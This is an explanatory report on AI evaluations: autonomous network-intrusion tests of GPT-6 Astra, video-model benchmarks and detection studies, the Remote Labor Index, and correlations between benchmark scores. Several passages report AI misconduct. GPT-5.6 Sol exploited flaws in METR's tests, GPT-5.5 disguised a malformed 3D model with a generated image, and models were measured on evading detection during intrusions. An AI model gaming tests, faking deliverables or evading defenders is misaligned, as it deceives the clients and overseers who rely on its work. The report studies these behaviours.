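AISI listed many limits on the result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a customer could get a public version to do. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards.

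A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems at once, although they still had no login credentials. Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not how often they would get inside on their own. AISI plans to fix the fault and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

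The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Most organisations depend on cloud services, and their networks are usually larger and contain a lot of old equipment. It's hard to say whether these differences make them easier or harder to attack. A bigger network takes longer to explore but is also more likely to contain a forgotten machine that nobody has updated.

The lack of defenders is probably the most serious gap in these tests, since a security team would have plenty of time to notice an agent that works for 15 hours. Getting better at breaking in doesn't seem to have made models much better at staying unnoticed. The security company Irregular tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, with an average success rate of 100% against Sol's 85%, but that the two models scored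 about the same on evasion challenges, at 52% and 51%.

Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's result on Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network, can both be right. The two organisations tested different targets from different starting positions, and "hardened" means only that someone has strengthened the defences, with no standard for how much.

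The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's own classification. OpenAI puts a model in its highest cyber category, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is the ability to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report, says that the agents' behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. But Zero Energy was a simulation, so it provides little evidence about the first condition.

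Peter Haigh is deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems fair, because a model could do a lot of harm without defeating the best-defended companies, and the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

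### Does coding skill produce intrusion skill?

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at both coding and intrusion. Learning to code may have taught it to break into networks, or OpenAI may have trained it separately for each.

Coding and network intrusion have a lot in common. An intruder has to understand software that someone else wrote, work out where it behaves differently from what its makers intended, and write programs to check. Programmers do much the same when they track down a fault. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, so a model that couldn't program would have been stuck early on.

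Anthropic supports the first explanation. In April 2026 it said that it hadn't explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities, and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic knows what went into the training, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But outsiders can't check it, and general training can include a lot of security material. Public code collections, for example, contain many fixes for security flaws, often with explanations of what was wrong. A model could learn much about intrusion from them even if nobody intended it to.

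The rival explanation is targeted training. Like coding, intrusion suits reinforcement learning because its outcomes can be checked. Developers also have a legitimate reason to train models for it, since their customers want to find weaknesses before attackers do. Some developers offer model variants specialised for cybersecurity. If a model's training data are private, a high score on a cyber range fits either explanation.

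The strongest experimental evidence against easy transfer comes from tests within coding. Shibaev and colleagues tested seven public models that other teams had trained further on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style faults. They gave the models three other tasks based on Django: writing a missing piece of code from its description, finishing a half-written piece, and finding and repairing a damaged one. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so transfer should have been easy. Yet the extra training improved performance little or not at all on the three tasks, or on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

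Shibaev and colleagues also trained models directly on each of the three tasks, and training on one didn't improve performance on the others. Learning to repair Django code, for example, didn't help a model write Django code, so it seems optimistic to expect it to help a model break into a company's network.

The results may not apply to the largest models. Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 32 billion weights and received narrow training on one kind of task. Frontier models are probably much larger and trained on a far wider mixture of tasks. Shibaev and colleagues accept that frontier models usually improve on many benchmarks at once, including some outside coding, which is better evidence of a general gain. Narrow training may teach a model the format of a test instead of the more widely useful skills that broad training teaches.

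Coding practice might also teach intrusion by accident. When GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's software tests, it did on a small scale what an intruder does to a network. If a developer's training tasks contain similar flaws and the scoring program doesn't detect when the model exploits them, reinforcement learning will reward the model for doing so. The developer could then truthfully say it had trained the model only on coding. This remains a conjecture, because METR's evaluation shows the behaviour but not its cause.

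In Irregular's tests, the skills that depend most on understanding software improved between Sol and Astra, while the ability to evade detection, which has less in common with programming, hardly changed. Transfer from coding would produce this pattern, but so could targeted training, since a developer that wants its model to help customers find weaknesses has little reason to train it to evade detection.

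To separate the explanations, a developer could train two copies of one model without security material, giving the first extra coding practice and the second an equal amount of practice at something unrelated. If only the first copy improved on a cyber range, coding skill would be the likely cause. The developer would need to check the training tasks carefully for exploitable flaws, because the coding copy might learn intrusion from them in the way just described.

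The origin of the intrusion skill makes no difference to a user or an attacker, because one set of weights can do both jobs either way, but it matters to developers who want one skill without the other. If intrusion comes from targeted training, a developer can leave that training out. If it comes with coding, every company that builds a better programming model also makes it better at intrusion, including companies that publish their weights. Haigh, citing AISI's estimate that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

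## Tests of synthetic video

No program can reliably judge whether a video looks right, so researchers mostly ask people which of two clips they prefer or whether a clip is real. Researchers use other AI models to check narrower points, such as whether a dropped ball falls as it should.

### Preference arenas

On a video arena, a visitor watches two clips that different models made from the same text prompt and votes for the better one, without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis runs one such arena, and a company called Arena, formerly LMArena, runs another. Both convert the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is:

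P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 50-point lead makes the exponent −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, so P is 1/1.75, or 57%. A 200-point lead gives 76%.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had two models tied for first place, more than 100 points ahead of the rest. This table lists the best model from each of the top five companies and the share of votes it would be expected to win against either leader.

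| Model | Maker | Rating | Expected wins against a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,211 | 50% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | 1,211 | 50% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | KlingAI | 1,099 | 34% |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,094 | 34% |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 1,080 | 32% |

All five are dedicated video models, although Google and OpenAI also make leading language models. xAI's Grok Imagine, at 1,078, is harder to classify. It shares the Grok name with xAI's language models, but xAI has disclosed nothing about how it built the system, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

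Rankings change quickly. Alibaba's Wan 3.0, another dedicated video model, entered Arena's top three in early September. By mid-November it had fallen to eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 in sixth and Seedance 2.5 in seventh, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary that tracks Chinese models. Models with published weights have also caught up. In June the best of them was more than 200 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' arena, for clips with or without sound. By November at least one was in the top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

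Gemini Omni Flash, which belongs to Google's general Gemini family, is the main exception to the pattern of dedicated models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as combining Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models. It accepts text, images, audio and video, but its only listed output is video with sound, so it couldn't write the report on water bills that the residents' video was meant to explain.

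Arenas can rank the same model differently. When Grok Imagine 1.0 came out, it ranked first for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis' arena but fourth on LMArena's, nine points behind Veo 3.1. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, so a slightly different mix of prompts or voters could easily reverse it.

### Automatic tests and physics

An arena vote doesn't show why a clip won. Automatic test suites address this by scoring separate qualities. VBench-2.0, released in 2025, covers five areas: how lifelike people look, how well the video follows instructions, creativity, physics and common sense. It relies partly on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images or video.

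*PVBench* (2026) tested six models, concentrating on physics. Seedance 2.5 did best overall, scoring 92.2 and 83.3 on two measures of whether the clip showed what the prompt asked for, and 68.4 on perceptual quality. On the four physical measures it scored between 30.0 and 55.6. Models did particularly badly on collisions, forces and changes in energy, and some models with the best-looking output ranked lower on physics.

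Each measure has its own scale, so the low physics scores don't mean that Seedance is a third as good at physics as at following prompts. It would help to know how real footage scores on the same measures, because a program that tracks objects through a clip makes its own errors. The finding that models rank differently on looks and physics is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing scales.

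The judges can also be unreliable. *PhyGround* (2026) warns that general vision-language models may miss subtle violations of physical laws in a clip that looks plausible, and that human raters have biases too. It breaks each law into specific questions and scores the answers from 1 to 5, so that a failure on one law is visible even when the clip looks good overall. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) takes its prompts from Physics-IQ, an older test that supplies a real video of what should happen after each prompt. The paper describes recent models as markedly better than those in the original Physics-IQ study, so the low scores don't mean that progress has stopped.

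The best result for a model from a general family comes from *Sci-VBench* (2026), which tests videos that require scientific knowledge and reasoning. Gemini Omni Flash had the highest averages of the 16 models, 3.38 and 3.18 on the test's two sets of scores. HappyHorse-1.1 came next with 3.15 and 3.06. Omni came out in May 2026, a month before HappyHorse-1.1, so being newer doesn't explain its lead. The lead is consistent with Gemini's general knowledge helping with video. But the margin is small, and Google may also have used more computing power or better video data, so the result is only weak evidence that combining general and video skills improves either.

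### Telling generated video from real video

Preference is a poor guide to realism, because viewers may like a glossy clip that nobody would mistake for real footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested realism directly. In November 2025, they showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Nine were real and nine came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

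Participants had predicted almost exactly that score for themselves, although they overrated how well they would do compared with other people. The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, so people might do better on typical output. But participants knew that some clips were fake, while someone scrolling through a feed may not even consider the possibility.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall figure of 60% from 87 people, who each judged 18 real and 18 generated clips. Accuracy varied widely with the way the clip was made:

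| Clips | Model | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Animated from a still image | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real footage | None | 64% |
| Real footage extended beyond its frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Generated from text alone | Veo 3 | 43% |

People took the Veo 3 clips for real more than half the time. That result rests on only six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. Each method also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Viewers judged real nature footage correctly only 48% of the time.

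In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each clip in a much larger set of 16,038 generated videos and 1,812 real ones. They were right 60.3% of the time about generated videos and 71.9% about real ones. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%.

These error rates would matter more in an ordinary feed, where most clips may be real. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, viewers spotted about 57% of generated clips but also called 36% of real ones fake. If 100 out of 1,000 clips were generated, viewers with the same error rates would suspect 57 of them and 324 real clips, so only 15% of the suspected clips would be fake. People would probably be less suspicious if they thought fakes were rare, but then they would miss more of them.

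### Do video models reason?

If a video model could reason about what it generates, it might take over some of the work that now needs a language model. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that this has begun. "Zero-shot" means that a model attempts a task from an instruction, without special training for it. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a text instruction, and the model generated an eight-second clip that was supposed to carry out the task. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle.

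"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports tests of Google's Veo 3 on 62 tasks, ranging from outlining objects and colouring photographs to sorting numbers and solving simple Sudokus. The researchers tried each task 12 times and judged the results themselves. They measured seven tasks more carefully. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. On outlining edges, it scored 0.77 within ten attempts, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. It did worse than chance on visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting an object.

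The maze result looks better than it is because a maze counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that had a 14% chance of solving any maze on each attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts. The true single-attempt rate may be higher, because some mazes are easier than others. The successful clip also has to be picked out. A program can do that for a maze, but for most videos a person would have to watch all ten.

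A language model may also have done some of the reasoning. In Google's service, one rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes and some other key tasks from the image alone. The video model therefore probably contributed to those results, but they tested the two models together.

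The paper's best argument is that its scores are a lower bound on ability. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, scores differed by as much as 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of the instruction, so a failure may reflect a bad prompt.

Later work mostly supports the claim that video models can attempt many visual tasks, but not the claim that they reason dependably. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and concluded that it was "not yet reliable" on its own. Veo 3 handled short sequences and local detail fairly well but struggled with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic.

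The most damaging evidence is that video models often reach the right answer through invalid steps. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) first scored only the final frame of each clip, and Veo 3.1 got 66% and Sora 2 got 70%. When it required the rest of the clip to be valid too, both fell below 30%. A maze clip could fail the stricter test because the circle passed through a wall, even if it finished in the right place. Coding tests that check only the output have the same weakness as scoring only the final frame.

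A video can look good even when the model that made it reasons poorly. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but solved only 1.6% of the reasoning tasks. Kling 1.6 dates from 2024, so the exact figure is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The design of video models may be part of the reason. Most are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, usually from all the frames at once. But a puzzle with many moves is easier to solve in order. *ViDecide* (2026) trained models to generate frames in sequence and to stop when the task was finished. These models did better than every alternative tested, including Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 without training on the task, and one version solved 77.9% of puzzles about connecting matching colours.

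Seedance and Veo had no training on the puzzles, so beating them isn't very informative. Two video models that other researchers had already trained on similar reasoning tasks are a better comparison, and they solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of the multi-step problems. Training alone evidently wasn't enough, and generating the frames in order seems to help a good deal. But this success came after special training on puzzles, so it isn't the zero-shot ability that Wiedemer and colleagues described.

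### Weaknesses that developers report

Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds, in November 2026. According to Mediasat, Google acknowledges that the model still has trouble with fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics. This is consistent with the independent tests, since fast sport is full of collisions and sudden changes of force, which *PVBench* found particularly difficult, and a script that changes quickly requires the model to keep track of many events in order.

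The list of weaknesses has changed since May, when Google DeepMind's model card for the first version included complex motion, accurate text and consistency across edits. Google now advertises stable faces, clothing and packaging text, even as the camera moves. These are Google's claims about its own product, and removing a weakness from the list doesn't prove that it has been fixed. Motion and physics are still on the list, though Google DeepMind also claimed in the May model card that the model could "simulate real-world physics".

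Allison Johnson, a reporter at The Verge, got mixed results from the first version. When she made clips of her child's stuffed toy, it suddenly changed orientation in the middle of a skydive. But PetaPixel's *Google's New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* (2026) reports that one of her fakes convinced her husband. A model that makes obvious mistakes in many clips can still be used to deceive people, because the user can discard the bad ones.

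### Why video has no doubling time

METR's time horizons are lengths of time, so it makes sense to ask how long they take to double. It doesn't make sense for video models' Elo ratings, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 2,000 isn't twice as good as 1,000. Artificial Analysis rates clips with and without sound on separate scales, so HappyHorse-1.0's ratings of 1,211 with sound and 1,357 without don't mean that sound made the clips worse.

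Every 120 points between two models' ratings on the same scale roughly doubles the higher-rated model's odds of winning a vote, so an analyst could calculate how long it takes for the best model's odds against an older one to double. The highest rating on LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) was 1383 in December. According to Arena (2026), it was 1381 in March and 1457 in May. At face value, these ratings imply that the May leader would win 61% of votes against the March leader. But a flat stretch followed by a jump is hardly a trend, and Arena's ratings can shift as new models and votes are added.

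Even a steady rise in the rating would be hard to interpret. A model could double its odds by producing sharper textures while its footballs still bounced wrongly, and the rating wouldn't show whether the textures or the motion had improved. It also wouldn't show how many usable minutes of film a customer could get.

METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take people, which works because tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for models. This measure doesn't transfer easily to video. Filming a cat takes a minute and animating one by hand can take weeks, but a video model uses about the same amount of computation for either clip.

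Detection studies offer a more natural scale, because a score of 50% means viewers are only guessing. The results so far can't show a trend, since each team chose its clips differently. A team could repeat one procedure every year with new models, using unselected clips of several lengths, and report the longest clip, in seconds, that viewers can't tell from real footage. Researchers could then estimate a doubling time for that length.

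## Tests that demand writing, code and media from one agent

Separate tests of each skill can't show whether a system can combine them. Graders can catch a video that contradicts the report it accompanies only if one task requires both and they judge the two together.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, released it in October 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report buying most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. They paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional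 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio production and architecture. Many projects need several skills. One is to build a web game, which requires working code, graphics, background music and sound effects. Another is to make five short animations of a pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models.

A score of 10% doesn't mean that agents can do 10% of freelance work, because the index covers only some kinds of project. Judges had to be able to inspect the finished work in a web browser, and Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index leans towards multimedia for this reason. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required talking to the client, and they left out content writing because AI could already do many writing projects.

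Three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass. Projects get no partial credit, so an excellent report with an unusable video counts as a failure.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is weak evidence of their reliability because judges can agree by rejecting nearly everything when almost all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2% of projects would agree about 96% of the time. Better evidence comes from the researchers, who reviewed every acceptance. Two of them also re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that the judges had rejected. That sample is still too small to rule out a false rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice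 the best score at launch.

### Scores since launch

The best agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six of the 240 projects. These were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. By July 2026, the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page showed much higher scores:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% |
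| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score equals about 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but probably not Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8. The leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do better.

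Better models explain only part of the increase, because the testers also improved the set-up. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest three had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised their work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more.

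Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had much more time and software than the launch agents. More time and software evidently weren't enough, so better models probably account for much of the later rise, although the critic may have helped too.

The index has no time horizon, because the agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. For example, the agents still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours.

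That finding also helps explain the gap between scores on two tests of professional work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74% on GDPval, whose tasks are mostly research and writing, and at 4% on the Remote Labor Index. They suggest the index is harder partly because its projects are longer and partly because models are weaker at multimedia. If length makes little difference within the index, weakness at multimedia is the more likely explanation.

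### Why projects fail

Mazeika and colleagues studied about 400 evaluations from the launch tests. They found that 45.6% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that didn't match, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Some deliverables had several of these faults.

Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Google's Veo 3 also produced eight-second clips in the reasoning tests described earlier, and the researchers had supplied it to agents that couldn't operate a desktop computer. So an agent may have called Veo 3 once and stopped. To finish the job, it would have had to plan dozens of clips, keep them consistent and edit them together.

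The index therefore tests an agent and its tools, not a single model. Brand and Burnham note that a model that relies on Veo has Veo's weaknesses too, including badly rendered text. A video project might fail because the language model's plan was bad or because the video model couldn't carry out a good one. In the newer set-up, agents can also animate a scene in Blender or edit footage in Kdenlive, both ordinary applications, without using a video model to generate any frames.

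An image generator can also help an agent hide a failure. One client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with floor plans and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

An automated judge could miss a fake like this. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The center argues that judging these projects requires computer skills that the agents lack, such as opening a 3D file and inspecting its geometry. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress but not for measuring how good the work is.

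Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that similarly couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or playing it. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data visualisation.

### How failures add up

Suppose the city wants four things: an analysis of its billing data, a written report, an interactive web page and a video. An agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

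0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So an agent that looks fairly reliable on four separate tests would complete the whole job only 41% of the time. As in the multi-step network attacks, modest gains in each part can produce a large gain overall. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had four independent parts, overall success rates of 2.5% for Manus and 15.8% for Fable 5 would imply success rates of about 40% and 63% on each part. Real projects vary in how many parts they have, so these numbers are only illustrative.

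Failures often share a cause. In one case that Scale AI describes, a client supplied a picture of a ring and wanted a different cut of diamond. The agent ignored the picture and generated two new images. As a result, they looked amateurish and didn't match each other.

Shared causes make failures cluster in the same jobs, which leaves more jobs with no failures. Suppose the agent misreads the billing data in 10% of jobs and gets all four parts wrong. To keep each part's overall success rate at 80%, it must get each part right in 89% of the remaining jobs. The chance of completing all four parts is 0.9 × 0.89⁴, or about 56%.

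Checking and retrying also raise the figure. Suppose a checker catches half of the failures, never rejects good work and allows one retry, which also succeeds 80% of the time. Each part's success rate then rises from 80% to 88%, and the chance of completing all four parts rises to 60%.

| Assumption | All four parts succeed |
|---|---|
| Failures never occur in the same job | 20% |
| Failures are independent | 41% |
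| A shared fault ruins 10% of jobs | 56% |
| Failures always occur together | 80% |
| Independent, and a checker catches half | 60% |
| Independent, and a checker catches all | 85% |

The 20% case is extreme, but a tight budget could move results toward it. An agent that spends most of its money on the video may have too little left for the report, and the reverse may happen in the next job.

The critic in the newer tests works like the checker in this example. The Center for AI Safety added it because agents overrated their own work. The center says the critic improves results, but gives no scores comparing results with and without it. The critic probably helps most with visible faults, such as a missing file. If the agent and the critic both misread the brief, retrying would repeat the mistake.

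None of these calculations accounts for parts that are good on their own but don't fit together. For example, a client would reject an accurate report on last year's bills if it came with an accurate video on this year's. So the true figure could be below 41% even if the failures were independent.

### Tests of mixed media

Other benchmarks require several kinds of output in one answer, usually on a smaller scale than a freelance project. UniM, which Li and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, covers seven modalities, including text, code and video. Its inputs and outputs are interleaved, meaning that different kinds of material alternate in one sequence. For example, a model might receive a paragraph, a chart and a clip, and have to answer with an explanation, a short program and a new clip. *IntReal* (2026), a newer benchmark for interleaved generation, describes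 UniM as allowing arbitrary combinations of inputs and outputs. This makes it harder to do well by mastering one pairing, such as turning text into pictures.

UniM comes closer than the Remote Labor Index to measuring what a model can produce directly. The index accepts a video made by any method, as long as a client would accept it. A test like UniM would therefore be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model could replace a pipeline, but a customer would learn more from the index.

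Some tests give the same tasks to pipelines of separate models and to unified multimodal models, which interpret and generate images with one network. *Uni-MMMU* (2025), which includes visual puzzles such as mazes, jigsaws and sliding tiles, tests GPT-4.1 calling OpenAI's image generator and lists the pair as a "unified model", although it is two models. Google's Nano Banana was the only system in that group that alternated text and images automatically. The researchers had to call the others repeatedly by hand.

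*Uni-MMMU* uses a model as the judge. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.72 on images and 0.74 on text, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is much more encouraging than the Center for AI Safety's experience, but judging whether a jigsaw is complete is presumably easier than judging whether an architect's client would accept a floor plan.

*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) classifies pipelines more strictly. It tests 21 unified models, which interpret and generate images themselves, and puts three agents in a separate group. In each agent, a language model plans the work and an external image generator makes the images (for example, Gemini with Nano Banana Pro). The agents typically use the strongest proprietary models, while the unified models all have published weights. An agent may therefore do better because its models are stronger, rather than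 because a pipeline is the better design. A fair comparison would have to control for model strength, as some training experiments do.

### No joint test of reports, intrusion and video

None of these benchmarks has a task in which one agent must write a report, break into a network and make a video. The Remote Labor Index comes closest, since it includes research, code and video, but it has no security projects, although Upwork has a category for information security. Even if an agent completed every project in the index and every run of Zero Energy, the results would not show whether it could use both sets of skills in one job.

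A realistic joint task could be based on security consulting. Companies already pay consultants to break into their networks with permission and report what they find, and some would also like a short video to train their staff. An agent could do the whole job inside a cyber range. A computer would score the intrusion, security experts would judge the report, and people without technical knowledge would watch the video and answer questions about it.

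The results should include a score for each part and the share of runs in which all three succeeded. The range could also keep a complete log of the agent's actions. Judges could then check whether the report and the video describe what the agent did, which is much harder in a test where the agent gathers its facts from the web.

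## Whether scores in different skills rise together

Researchers can compare models' results on separate tests, even without a single test that covers all the skills. If the models that write the best code also write the best reports and break into the most networks, the skills may have a common basis. If the rankings differ, each skill probably needs its own training.

### From correlations to a general factor

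A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If we plot each model's coding score against its writing score, a correlation of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. Below 0, models with higher coding scores tend to have lower writing scores. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect it.

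Fifty-nine benchmarks make 1,711 pairs, too many to interpret one at a time, so researchers condense them using principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

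If the first component accounts for most of the variance, you can predict most of a model's scores fairly well from one number. If all the benchmarks also have positive weights, the component is a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for human intelligence in 1904, because people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. In human tests, the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

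The share is easy to calculate if every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r. All K benchmarks then get the same weight. That weight is 1/√K, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without this constraint, bigger weights alone would raise the variance.

The plain sum of the K scores has a variance of K + K(K−1)r, because each benchmark contributes 1 and each of the K(K−1) ordered pairs contributes r. Multiplying the sum by 1/√K divides its variance by K, which leaves 1 + (K−1)r. The benchmarks have a total variance of K, so the first component's share is

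share = (1 + (K−1)r) / K

If every pair among four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.68, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.68)/4, or 76%, of the variance in scores. It would explain 25% even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. A share of 50% requires a correlation of only 0.25 with three benchmarks but 0.49 with 39.

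If a fifth benchmark, perhaps for video, had no correlation with the other four, the first component would give it a weight of zero and keep its variance of 3.04. The total variance would rise to 5, so the component's share would fall to 61%. That is still slightly more than human intelligence tests usually yield, even though the component would be unrelated to video. A large first component therefore doesn't show that every skill tested is related to it.

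### One factor, two or three

Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors underlying the models' scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, according to the ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a different approach. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor, which Krakauer reports accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it achievement instead of intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

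Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15 according to its methods section). The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small gap suggests that a model's ranking depends much more on its general ability than on the kind of test. But the categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other". A correlation between maths and coding tests is weak evidence about writing reports or breaking into networks, and no evidence about making video.

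In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham found a first component that explained about half the variance in benchmark scores and a second that was borderline significant. The second had positive weights on tests of agents doing office and computer tasks, and negative weights on very hard maths and on VideoMME, which asks questions about videos. A colleague who saw the weights recognised Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agent work but less impressive at maths and vision. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models.

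Burnham filled gaps in his data using the scores of the five most similar models. This could make the models look more alike than they are, and so enlarge the first component. It probably doesn't fully explain the component's size, since Epoch's correlations, which use only actual scores, are also high.

The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement between studies to differences in the models and tests they used. Most of these studies use some form of factor analysis, which can detect only abilities that vary within the sample. If no model in a sample can break into a network, or if every model can do it perfectly, their scores are identical and intrusion can't appear as a factor. A skill may therefore appear as a factor for a few years, while some models have it and others don't, and then disappear.

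### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, and 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and weighted all five benchmarks almost equally.

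Leaving out the science benchmark raised the number of models to 22. Krakauer sorted these models into four periods. The last column below shows the formula's result for his average correlation in each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component, as reported | First component, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
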